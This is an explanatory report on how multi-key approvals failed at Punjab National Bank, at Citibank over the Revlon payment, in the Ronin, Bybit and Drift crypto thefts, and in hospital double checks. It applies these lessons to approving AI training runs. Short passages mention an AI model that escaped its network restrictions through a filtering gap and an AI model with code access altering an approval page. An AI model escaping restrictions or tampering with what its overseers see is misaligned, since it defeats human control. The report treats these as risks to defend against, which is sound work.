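Senior inspectors visited Brady House ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported nothing adverse. The branch itself had warned in a 2012 memo that staff had not answered almost half the points from its annual inspection. A confidential RBI assessment obtained by The Wire found that PNB's internal auditors had not commented on the failure to rotate staff, although bank policy specifically required them to.

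The branch's success may have made people less likely to question its business. Its import and export business reached $3.3 billion in the year to March 2017, up by half in two years, largely thanks to Modi's companies. The investigators thought that growth should have raised questions, but the regional office saw Brady House as a star performer.

### The warnings of 2016

The RBI warned banks about misuse of SWIFT well before the fraud came to light. A 2025 ruling on one of the accused, Special CBI Court, Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517*, gives the sequence:

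- On August 3, 2016, the RBI told banks to audit their SWIFT systems. PNB managers met six days later and discussed connecting SWIFT to the ledger.
- On August 10, the RBI warned of a similar fraud at another state-owned bank. It advised banks to consider connecting the two systems.
- On August 23, PNB's chief executive approved a proposal from the IT department to wait for a planned software upgrade before connecting them.
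- On October 27, the RBI sent an urgent questionnaire. A PNB general manager replied, falsely, that no financial SWIFT message could go out without a ledger entry.

The RBI could not tell from outside that the bank's reply was wrong, much as McNamara could not tell that the Minuteman lock was open. Asking for one day's SWIFT messages and the matching ledger entries would have been a better test than a questionnaire.

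All 150 of the unpaid LoUs for Modi's companies date from February to May 2017, after these warnings. Acting on the warnings would not have saved the whole billion dollars, though, because the companies used at least some of the new loans to repay earlier ones. If the branch had stopped issuing LoUs in August 2016, PNB would probably have owed a large sum on the older ones instead.

The RBI (2018) attributed the fraud to "delinquent behaviour by one or more employees" and a failure of internal controls. It later fined PNB 20 million rupees, roughly $300,000, for breaking RBI rules on SWIFT, according to BloombergQuint's *RBI Slaps Rs 2-Crore Fine On Punjab National Bank*.

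### What the courts have decided

Most of the account of who did what comes from prosecutors, the bank and witness statements to police. The London court examined this evidence in 2021 to decide whether Britain could extradite Modi. It found a prima facie case, meaning there was evidence on which a court could convict him, but it did not decide whether he was guilty.

Modi denies wrongdoing. His lawyers argued that PNB had knowingly and openly given his companies an unsecured credit facility, which the companies had repaid for years. The judge called this inherently implausible, given the size of the debt, and noted that the LoUs were missing from the ledger and that the companies could not produce any approval for such a facility. If a trial court accepted the defence, the lesson for multi-key approval would be that managers can tolerate breaches of their own rules, which better passwords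 would not prevent.

In September 2025 the Mumbai court discharged K.V. Brahmaji Rao, a former executive director of PNB, before trial. It found no evidence of dishonest intent and ruled that a lapse of duty would not by itself be a crime. It also noted that the IT department, which had proposed the delay in connecting the systems, did not report to Rao. Shetty remained an accused in the case.

In 2026 the CBI charged a former PNB internal auditor with conspiring to help Choksi's side of the scheme, as Joshi reports in *CBI Chargesheets Former Auditor, 3 Gitanjali Gems Executives*. If the CBI proves this, at least one person whose job was to check the approvers was working with them.

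According to the latest reports, neither Modi nor Choksi had returned to India. A British court refused in March 2026 to reopen Modi's extradition appeal, and sources cited in The New Indian Express's *Nirav Modi loses final legal challenge in Europe* (2026) said he had also lost at the European Court of Human Rights. On July 28, India's foreign ministry was still waiting for British proceedings to end, according to IANS's *Nirav Modi Extradition After UK Legal Proceedings End* (2026). Belgium's top court rejected Choksi's final appeal in December 2025, but he was still in a Belgian jail in early September 2026, as Raj (2026) reports in *India renews Choksi extradition push*.

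### Collusion in other frauds

Approvers can all make the same mistake without colluding, as when three people at Citibank misread the same screen and let through a mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders. Collusion is harder to detect than a shared mistake because colluders also hide the evidence.

The largest collection of cases is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers, in 143 countries and territories. Two or more perpetrators took part in 49% of them.

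| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

Employees who colluded often did so with someone outside the organization. Median losses were $200,000 when employees colluded with other employees, $240,000 with vendors and $372,000 with customers. The PNB allegations involve both colleagues and a customer.

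ACFE suggests that losses rise with the number of perpetrators partly because a group can get around controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, and PNB would be an example, but the figures cannot prove it, because a large fraud may need more people to carry out. Seniority could also explain part of the gap. Executives caused median losses of $475,000, compared with about $50,000 for ordinary employees, and may find it easier to recruit accomplices.

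The way investigators work could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are ten small frauds and ten large ones, each committed by two people. Investigators always find both culprits in the large frauds, but in half of the small ones they stop after the first confession. Their files will then show five lone fraudsters, all with small losses, and fifteen pairs, ten of them with large losses.

The sample is also probably skewed toward large frauds, because ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. It leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and attempts that failed because a second approver refused. The 49% is a share of known frauds, so it can't be used to estimate how often two approvers will collude. It does show that investigators meet collusion routinely, which is reason enough to design for it.

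### What each remedy would have caught

If each login had required something that only its owner carried, such as a security token, Shetty could not have acted as both sender and reviewer. He would have needed a colleague to take part in every fraudulent message, and the bank would have had a reliable record of who approved what. But the CBI alleges that Shetty had a willing junior colleague, and two colluding employees could have sent the same messages using their own logins.

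Rotation would have broken up such a partnership. Under the three-year rule, Shetty should have left Brady House by about April 2013, four years before he retired. The fraud would already have been running for two years by then, so rotation would have limited the damage but not prevented the fraud. A successor would have had a good chance of noticing, because the scheme needed someone to keep issuing new LoUs before the old ones fell due.

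The bank discovered the unrecorded LoUs seven and a half months after Shetty retired on May 31, 2017. In January 2018, Modi's companies asked for new LoUs, and a manager insisted on a cash deposit for the full amount. The companies replied that they had received such credit for years. Staff then found eight old LoUs that were about to fall due and did not appear in the ledger, and a wider search found the rest. A two-week compulsory holiday might have revealed nothing, because Shetty had allegedly extended the LoUs to run for almost a year.

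ACFE's figures are consistent with a benefit from rotation. Organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those without, and discovered frauds after 8 months instead of 12. This is again only an association, because larger organisations are more likely both to rotate staff and to have the other controls that ACFE studied.

New staff can also be asked to continue the old arrangement. An employee who took over some of Shetty's work told investigators that, in December 2017, her supervisor said he had been asked at a meeting with Modi to keep issuing LoUs without ledger entries, as Shetty had done. The London judge accepted her statement as evidence of links between Modi and bank officials, but noted that it might be inadmissible as proof of what Modi's side had asked for. If the request was real, rotation worked only because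 someone in the new team did not comply.

Reconciling SWIFT messages with the bank's ledger would have caught the fraud earliest. The first fake LoU, in March 2011, left a SWIFT message with no ledger entry, and a check the next morning would have exposed it no matter how many people at the branch were involved. Someone outside the branch, or at least someone who treated a missing report as an alarm, would have had to do the check. Connecting the two systems would have been better still, because SWIFT could then have refused any message without a ledger entry.

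An AI company could likewise compare the jobs its chips ran with the jobs its keyholders approved. An unapproved training run would show up as computing time with no matching approval, unless the people who started it could also edit the usage records.

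## Citibank's Revlon payment: three approvers misled by the same screen

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million of interest to companies that had lent money to Revlon, the cosmetics maker, but sent them about $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Every approval was genuine, and unlike the staff accused in the Punjab National Bank case, the three did not collude.

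Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, tried the dispute over the money and ruled in February 2021. His findings of fact show what each of the three people saw and believed. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit repeated them almost word for word in its ruling on the appeal, *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022).

### An interest payment entered as a full repayment

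In 2016 Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion for seven years from a large group of lenders. Citibank, as the lenders' agent, collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. By August 2020 Revlon was in such financial trouble that investors were trading the loan at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

Five of the lenders were swapping their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one. Revlon owed those five interest up to the day of the swap and decided, for administrative convenience, to pay the other lenders their interest on the same day. No lender was supposed to receive any principal, the sum originally lent.

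Citibank handled the loan with a program called Flexcube. The easiest way to carry out the swap, and perhaps the only one, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Flexcube would then pay all the lenders their interest. Staff would direct the $894 million principal to a "wash account" inside the bank, and then set the loan up again without the five departing lenders.

This was risky because most Flexcube payments go to outsiders, so the program wired out any payment unless someone overrode the default. According to the bank's manual, staff who wanted to keep principal inside the bank had to set "ALL" of three fields (FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL) to the wash account. The three people who handled the payment all believed that setting PRINCIPAL alone was enough.

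### The three approvals

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" review because three people looked at each transaction. A maker entered the payment, a checker verified it, and an approver gave final consent. For the Revlon payment, the maker was Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi and the checker was Arokia Raj. Both worked for Wipro, a company based in India, and handled only Citibank business. The approver, Vincent Fratta, was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

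1. Between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m., the maker entered the transaction, set PRINCIPAL to the wash account and left FRONT and FUND alone. The maker then emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account.
2. The checker reviewed the transaction, believed the same thing, and asked the approver for final approval in an email that included the note "Principal set to Wash".
3. The approver replied: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."
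4. When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds "will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the checker clicked yes.
5. At 6:53 p.m. the maker sent the checker the supporting documents. Screenshots listed both $7.8 million of interest and $894 million of principal under "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing odd in this, on the assumption that Flexcube had paid the principal into the wash account.

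The two reviews and the release took little more than 15 minutes. At about nine the next morning, the checker began routinely comparing the previous day's debits and credits. By 9:37 the checker had told the approver that the principal seemed to have left the bank.

### Why the third approval added so little

The three keyholders were fairly independent on paper, since they differed in rank and role and the approver worked for a different company from the other two. But they had no separate evidence. Each in effect checked whether the wash account was in the right field, and all three had the same wrong idea of which fields counted. A third reviewer might have caught a mistyped account number, but even a fourth or fifth who shared this misunderstanding would have approved the payment. This was a common-cause failure, and an attacker who can alter what approvers see can produce one deliberately,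 as thieves have done with cryptocurrency wallets.

The emails made an independent judgement less likely because the checker stated "Principal set to Wash" as fact in the request, although the approver was supposed to verify it.

The warning before release gave new information, but only the checker saw it, after the approver had already agreed. It also left out the amount, so the same message would have appeared if Flexcube had been about to send $7.8 million, as everyone expected. Most Flexcube payments go to outsiders, so staff had presumably clicked through the warning many times.

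The manual was correct, so a reviewer who had compared the entry with it line by line would have found the two missing fields. But this check would fail whenever the manual was wrong.

The same checker who had passed the payment in the evening found the error within about 40 minutes the next morning. The checker still thought the Flexcube settings were right, but the morning's comparison showed where the money had gone, which the entry form did not. This suggests that Citibank would have gained more from showing its existing reviewers different evidence than from adding another reviewer.

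Citibank's staff did their comparison on time, unlike Punjab National Bank's staff, who neglected a similar one for years. They found the error, but the money had left the evening before.

### The case for blaming the software

The approver first blamed a technical fault, and that morning warned colleagues in an email headed "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work". By early afternoon the approver had learned that Flexcube had worked as configured and that the staff had left two fields unset.

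Even so, Flexcube deserves a good part of the blame. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's analysis, describes a screenshot of the entry in which the user "clearly directs" the principal to an internal account. Most people would take that to mean the principal was staying in the bank. Staff also had to enter a full repayment to pay some interest, and if they filled in only one of three fields correctly, the program sent the money out without flagging the inconsistency.

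Reversing the default would have been awkward because staff would have had to override it for most payments. A simpler fix would have been for Flexcube to reject any entry in which only some of the three fields pointed to the wash account. Someone who fills in one field and leaves the other two blank has probably made a mistake. Either change would probably have prevented this payment.

The appeal judges called it "a ministerial error", meaning a clerical one, and the manual's instruction was explicit. But whether the staff or the software was at fault matters less for the design of an approval procedure. Suppose the maker had set all three fields correctly and a bug had made Flexcube wire out the principal anyway. The reviewers would have seen a correct form and the same warning, and they would still have approved the payment. They were checking their instructions to the program, so they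 could not detect that it would do something different.

The reply is right about the cause, but it is wrong if it means that the approvals did their job. Banks require several approvals partly to catch failures elsewhere, including in software. A better form would have removed one source of error but left the procedure just as weak against other misleading screens. Six-eye review may still have caught many ordinary mistakes in other payments, and one failure doesn't show how often it worked.

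### What a statement of the expected outcome would have changed

All three people knew that the lenders should get their interest and the principal should stay in the bank. They were wrong only about how to make Flexcube do that. Suppose someone had written down, from Revlon's instructions and without looking at Flexcube, that $7.8 million should leave the bank, and Flexcube had shown the total it was about to wire. The reviewers would then have been comparing $7.8 million with about $902 million, without needing to know what FRONT and FUND meant.

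Citibank already had the information to make this comparison. At 4:54 p.m., Revlon had sent it enough to cover the interest but nothing for the principal, so the other $894 million was the bank's own money. At about 5:30 p.m., shortly before the payments, the same team sent notices giving the exact interest each lender would receive.

Early the next morning, a fund administrator for HPS, an investment firm that managed part of the loan, compared the payment with Citibank's notice and wrote of being surprised by a full repayment because the notice did not mention one. The comparison required only the notice and the amount received. Lowenstein Sandler (2021) reports that Furman contrasted the rigorous checks on Citibank's wires with the industry's general lack of rigorous controls over payment notices. If Citibank had linked its wires to its notices, its system could have held any wire that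 did not match its notice.

Some versions of this check would have failed. The maker saw the $894 million figure that evening and dismissed it, because "Amount Paid" could include a transfer between the bank's own accounts. The check has to compare the expected figure with the money leaving the bank, and the system should hold the payment when the two differ, so that nobody can dismiss the difference with a click. The notices also came from the team that processed the payment, so if that team had misread Revlon's instructions, the notice and the payment could have matched and both been wrong. It would be better for someone outside the team to write the expected figure.

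Approvers of a training run could easily repeat Citibank's mistake. A job's settings might describe its network access as "restricted", and a head of research, a head of safety and a chief scientist might all read that word and approve the run. The model that escaped OpenAI's restrictions in September 2026 also had restricted network access, but the filtering had a gap. The stated expected outcome would be that the job cannot reach any outside address, and a separate tool would test this before the run began by trying to reach some from inside the sandbox. The same could be done for the number of chips in use and whether the monitoring is receiving data. Such tests find only the gaps someone thought to look for, but they can reveal errors in the settings page that three people reading it would miss.

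### Two years in court and six years under orders

Citibank began asking for its money back at about 2:25 p.m. on August 12. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten others, who represented 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. Under a New York rule, creditors may keep a mistaken payment of what they are owed if they did not know about the mistake and did nothing dishonest to cause it. The appeal judges overturned his ruling on September 8, 2022. They held that the lenders had enough warning of a mistake and had no right to repayment when Citibank paid them, because the loan was not due for another three years. *Inquiry Notice Resolves the Billion Dollar Blunder* (Equipment Finance Advisor, 2022) reports that the court refused a rehearing on October 12, which left the lenders obliged to return the $500 million.

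The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted sooner. On October 7, 2020, eight weeks after the payment, they issued orders against Citigroup and Citibank. According to Citigroup's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2020), the orders required plans to improve risk management, compliance, data quality and internal controls, and Citibank agreed to pay a $400 million penalty. Banking Dive attributes the OCC's order partly to the Revlon payment. That order covered problems well beyond the payment, so the penalty doesn't measure the cost of the six-eye failure.

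The OCC also told Citi to "maximize straight-through processing", in which payments run from instruction to completion without manual entry. Automation would prevent a maker from leaving two fields unset. But a wrong setting in an automated system can affect every payment of that type without anyone seeing them, so the bank would still need to compare the result with what it expected.

Citi has struggled to satisfy the orders. In July 2024 the OCC (2024) fined Citibank $75 million for missing deadlines and making too little progress, and added new requirements. A Federal Reserve fine brought the total to almost $136 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025). The OCC withdrew the added requirements in December 2025 but left its 2020 order in place. By October 2026, Citi hoped to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of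 2027 and persuade the regulators to lift the 2020 orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

The following month, news broke of another error. A British subsidiary had understated its risk-weighted assets by $35 billion, more than a fifth of its total. Risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank must hold. 金融界's *英国子公司低估风险资产350亿美元 花旗(C.US)解除美国监管限制之路蒙阴影* (2026) reports that the subsidiary had used an internal risk model for some trades without regulators' approval. Citi said it had found and fixed the problem that summer, and that the subsidiary had met the minimum requirements throughout. Some analysts expected the error to prolong the regulators' testing of Citi's fixes, but thought the bank was unlikely to have to start again.

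## Cryptocurrency wallets: keys held together and transactions signed unseen

Cryptocurrency systems can enforce multi-key approval more strictly than Citibank did, because software checks the signatures and no manager can waive the rule. Companies often keep large sums in a multisignature wallet, or multisig, which releases money only when k of n listed keys have signed the transaction. The wallet is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Thieves have still stolen from such wallets, in one case more than a billion dollars, without breaking the cryptography. They got valid signatures, either because one company controlled too many of the keys or because the signers could not see what they were signing.

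### Ronin: five signatures from one company

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which held their assets on the larger Ethereum blockchain. Nine computers called validators checked withdrawals, and the bridge paid out if five of them signed.

On March 23, 2022, an attacker produced five signatures and withdrew 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a token tied to the dollar). UPI (2022) reported that the FBI put the loss at $620 million and blamed two hacking groups linked to North Korea.

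Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran a fifth. In November 2021 the network had so many users that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions, and Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later, an intruder in Sky Mavis's systems could get Axie DAO's signature as well as Sky Mavis's four. The intruder got in through a single employee, according to Ronin's later post-mortem, *Back to Building*.

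The quorum was five validators, but an attacker never had to compromise five parties. The table shows the fewest parties an attacker would have needed to compromise, assuming a different party ran each of the five validators outside Sky Mavis.

| Arrangement | Signatures required | Parties to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 5 of 9 | 2 (Sky Mavis and any other) |
| With the leftover permission | 5 of 9 | 1 (Sky Mavis) |
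| With the quorum raised after the theft and no leftover permission | 8 of 9 | 5 (Sky Mavis and four others) |

The nominal quorum is the number of signatures required, and the effective quorum is the number of parties needed to provide them. Ronin's effective quorum would have been only two even without the leftover permission.

An AI company could have the same gap without noticing it. Suppose the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each hold a signing key, but the same administrators manage all three laptops and can reset all three accounts. Someone who takes over one administrator's account may be able to produce all three signatures.

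### Why nobody removed the permission

Sky Mavis asked for the permission because its network was overloaded, but nobody had an urgent reason to remove it afterward, since a leftover permission doesn't make any transaction fail. If Axie DAO had set an end date when it granted the permission in November 2021, the permission would have expired without anyone having to remember it. The equivalent at an AI company might be a deputy who gets a second executive's approval rights during a busy launch and still has them a year later.

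The theft also went unnoticed for six days. Sky Mavis learned of it on March 29, when a user reported that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. As at Punjab National Bank, a daily comparison of the money held with the money owed would have revealed the loss much sooner, even if the signatures looked genuine.

Sky Mavis raised the quorum to eight of nine and replaced its own validators. It later increased the number of validators to 11 and aimed for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. It also commissioned audits and redesigned the bridge so that very large withdrawals would need a person to act.

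Ronin called the small number of validators the "root cause". This is only partly right, because extra validators help only if separate parties control them. With 21 validators and a quorum of 11, a company that ran 11 of them could still lose everything in one break-in. Neither post-mortem lists an expiry rule for permissions among the repairs. Sky Mavis did promise a "zero-trust" system, which verifies and authorises every connection and might catch an old permission if someone keeps its rules up to date.

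A much larger quorum did not protect Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies. Each of its 150 validators was supposed to hold only a portion of a signing key, and a signature required 100 of them. *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* (White) describes the theft of about $12 million in a transaction signed with that key. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed, but it had not published an explanation. It seems unlikely that the thief broke into 100 separately run validators, so the effective quorum was probably far below 100.

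### The cost of a higher quorum

Sky Mavis had chosen a 5 of 9 rule because some validators fell behind the blockchain or got stuck while catching up. If each validator were unavailable one day in ten, like the keyholders in the earlier illustration, that rule would stall on fewer than one day in a thousand, while the new 8 of 9 rule would stall on more than one day in five. The new rule was therefore practical only if Sky Mavis also made the validators more reliable.

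*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) models this trade-off for owners who may lose their keys for good. The best threshold typically falls over time, because people lose keys over long periods. Lowering the threshold makes sense for someone who cannot replace a lost key, but a company can usually appoint a new keyholder. It therefore has less reason to lower its quorum if it replaces missing keyholders promptly.

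### Bybit: three genuine signatures on the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, required three signers to approve a transfer, so no one person could move the money. It still lost about $1.5 billion on February 21, 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

Bybit was moving ether from a cold wallet, which exchanges keep offline for safety, to one it used more actively. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, says that the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve the transfer. Zhou approved it from home in Singapore. About half an hour later, Bybit's chief financial officer phoned to say that all the ether was gone.

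The executives had reviewed the transfer on a web page run by Safe, an outside company that provides multisig software. The page showed the routine transfer they expected, but the transaction they actually signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

The thieves had altered Safe's page. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports the interim findings of Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft. Sygnia found the altered code on every computer Bybit had used to sign the transaction, and no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own infrastructure. Safe's team confirmed in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) that the attack came through one Safe developer's computer. The team added that outside researchers had found no flaw in the wallet program itself.

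The nominal quorum was three, but the thieves had to compromise only one party, Safe. It held none of the keys, but its web page determined what every keyholder saw. The thieves designed what the page showed to mislead, unlike the screen that confused Citibank's approvers.

If an AI company's keyholders all approve training runs on one internal web page, anyone who can edit that page could do the same. That might be an engineer, an intruder or an AI model with access to the company's code.

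### Whether the signers should have noticed

The signers had a second screen to check, on their hardware wallets. A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps a signing key off the computer and prompts its owner to confirm each signature. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing firm that worked on the case, said the signers had approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. His account makes the theft sound like simple carelessness.

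Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, agree that the signers trusted the web page and signed blind, but their analysis helps explain why. Some hardware wallets cannot interpret such a transaction at all. Others can list its parts but show the most important one as a long string of characters that people cannot read. The false transaction did differ from an ordinary transfer in the field that gives the type of operation, but a signer who spotted this might not have been alarmed, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same unusual setting on January 14.

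Most cryptocurrency wallets have this problem. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) argues that engineers designed wallet signing for computers to verify, with little thought for whether people could understand it. Users therefore get into the habit of approving things they cannot read.

The benefit of adding signers depends on how likely each one is to notice a problem. Suppose each has a one in five chance of spotting the difference on the device, independently of the others. Three signers would then catch it about half the time, and ten would catch it almost nine times out of ten. If the text is unreadable and each signer's chance is one in a hundred, ten signers would miss it about 90% of the time. Making the device's display readable would have protected Bybit more than adding several executives as signers.

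Investigators also struggled to establish what the signers had seen. The thieves put the original page back two minutes after the theft, and Sygnia relied on copies left in the signers' browsers and in web archives. Rivas and colleagues had to infer what was on the screens. If Bybit's approval records had included a copy of what each signer saw, investigators could have checked directly.

Bybit had an automated system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it didn't stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security firm Check Point explained that such systems look for odd patterns. A transaction can look normal when an attacker has deceived the people authorised to approve it.

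Bybit could have learned from earlier cases. BlockSec (2025), a blockchain security firm, identifies two similar thefts in 2024. The exchange WazirX lost over $200 million and Radiant, another cryptocurrency business, lost about $58 million after signers approved malicious transactions through Safe wallets. Zhou later said, "I should have paid more attention on this area." Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, which sells a competing system, thought Safe's product suited hobbyists better than large exchanges.

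### Checking the transaction on a second system

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its passwords and keys. CoinGape's *Safe Confirms Full Infrastructure Reset After February Bybit Hack* adds that Safe introduced real-time threat detection and transaction checks by a third party. Safe's servers also now reject a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match it, according to Rivas and colleagues. These repairs make the same attack harder, but a customer who looks only at Safe's page still relies on one company to describe the transaction correctly.

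Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a check that does not depend on that page. On a separate, secure computer, a signer calculates the transaction's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the transaction changes. The signer compares it, character by character, with the hash on the hardware wallet. If the two differ, the wallet is about to sign a different transaction.

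The second computer must not get its description of the transaction from the same compromised source, or it could calculate the false transaction's fingerprint and find a perfect match. *Multisig SOP*, a checklist for people who sign such transactions, addresses this by telling signers to check that the coordinator has confirmed the transaction on a trusted channel, and to simulate the transaction to see whether it has the expected result. In Bybit's case, a simulation could have shown that no ether would move and that the wallet would start running a different program. Signers could have understood that result without being able to read the code, just as Citibank's reviewers could have understood a figure for the money leaving the bank, had they been given one.

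Such checks take time, and busy executives will be tempted to skip them. Rivas and colleagues think designers should assume that people will sign blind. They suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers. Its messages would be easier to display in plain language, and it could not hand control to another program. They also suggest an internal service to check each transaction against fixed rules. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a separate approval route for changes like the one Bybit's executives unknowingly signed.

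European payment rules already require a partial version of this protection. The code that authorises a customer's payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. Bybit's signatures passed an equivalent test because they matched the malicious transaction exactly, but the signers had no trustworthy description of that transaction.

### Drift: two of five, with no delay

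On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports Drift's statement that the thieves had seized the administrative powers of its Security Council. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the theft to North Korean hackers who exploited the trust of people at Drift.

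The council had five signers, and any two could act. BlockSec concluded, from public blockchain data and Drift's early statements, that the attacker had used phishing or misleading requests to get two of them to sign malicious transactions. The attacker used the signed transactions later. The effective quorum was therefore two, the same as the nominal one, which was too low for a council that controlled so much money.

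Drift had also given up a chance to catch the mistake. QuillAudits, a security firm that sells monitoring, points out that on March 27, five days before the theft, Drift moved the council to a setup with a 2 of 5 quorum and no time lock. A time lock is a required wait between approval and execution, during which other people can object. With a two-day wait, the three signers who had not been deceived might have noticed the pending change of control and stopped it. But a wait helps only if somebody is watching, and at Ronin, where a theft went unnoticed for six days, two days might have made no difference.

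The old signatures stayed valid until the attacker used them, much like the forgotten permission at Ronin. An expiry time would have forced the attacker to act quickly or deceive the signers again. Keyholders' approvals of a training run should also expire, so that signatures given in March cannot start the run in June, after the code or the evidence has changed.

After the theft, Drift froze its services and removed the compromised wallets from its multisig, according to CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update*. Beyond these emergency measures, Drift would need a higher quorum, a delay for major changes and expiring signatures to fix the weaknesses in its approval rule.

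### The wallets that have not failed

We can learn little from these cases about how often multi-key approval fails, because thieves succeeded in all of them. At the time of the Bybit theft, Safe's wallets held over $100 billion in more than seven million accounts, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. Bybit lost about 1.5% of that sum, but this percentage is a poor estimate of the risk to a large company, because thieves choose valuable targets and the total includes accounts that nobody may ever have tried to rob. Like ACFE's fraud figures, the percentage also leaves out attempts that a second signer stopped.

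The change in thieves' methods is more encouraging. S&P Global's *Bybit Hack Underlines Importance of Cyber Resilience* (2025) notes that the largest cryptocurrency thefts used to exploit flaws in blockchain code or bridges, whereas the Bybit theft was part of a newer trend of attacking the people and equipment that operate wallets. Thieves may have begun targeting signers partly because the code had become harder to break.

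Having no multi-key approval can be worse. Resolv, another cryptocurrency project, was robbed ten days before Drift, and Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* attributes the theft to Resolv's lack of any multisig. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, four times as much as was taken from Bybit. EconoTimes' *Binance Estimates $6.3 Billion Loss After Unauthorized Withdrawal Requests* (2026) reports that Binance found no sign that its private keys had been exposed. Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026) explains that the thieves did not need the keys, because Binance's own systems signed the transactions the thieves wrote. Exchanges let the kind of wallet that was robbed pay customers without human approval so that withdrawals are quick. A rule like the one Sky Mavis adopted for very large withdrawals might have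 made someone look at some of the payments before they went out.

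## Hospital double checks and emergency access: how often independence and overrides hold up

Hospitals offer better data than the inquiries into Punjab National Bank, Citibank and Bybit, which cannot show how often the same approvals work on an ordinary day. Nurses check one another's work many times a shift, and researchers have observed them in person and counted what they did. Hospital record systems also log who overrides an access rule, which shows how often people use an emergency route once they have one.

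### The independent double check

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines, such as insulin, opioids and chemotherapy drugs, before a patient receives them. Children's hospitals often apply the rule more widely, because children's doses are harder to work out and children tolerate mistakes less well.

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg, and the medicine contains 24 mg per millilitre. The right dose is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and draws up 13.1 ml. In an independent check, the second nurse calculates the dose from the chart before hearing the first result, gets 7.5 ml, and then sees that the two answers differ.

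If the first nurse instead asks a colleague to check 315 mg for a 21 kg child, the colleague may only confirm that the arithmetic is correct. Researchers call this a primed check. Citibank's checker primed the approver in the same way by writing "Principal set to Wash" in the approval request.

Even when nurses follow the procedure, their checks are not fully independent. If the chart lists the wrong weight, both nurses will calculate the same wrong dose.

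### What nurses did on nine wards in Sydney

The best measurements come from a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Between April and September 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Observers with nursing or pharmacy training, who did not see the patients' charts, recorded each dose and how the second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the charts to find errors.

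The hospital required an independent double check for most medicines. Under its policy, nurses were not to share details with each other before or during the check, and a flow chart set out each nurse's role.

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
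| Incomplete or no double check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |

Compliance with the rule was 93.5% if every completed check counts, but only 1% by the standard in the hospital's own policy. The usual rate may be even lower, since nurses probably took more care with an observer beside them.

The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except giving a dose at the wrong time. These rates do not mean that seven in ten doses harmed a child.

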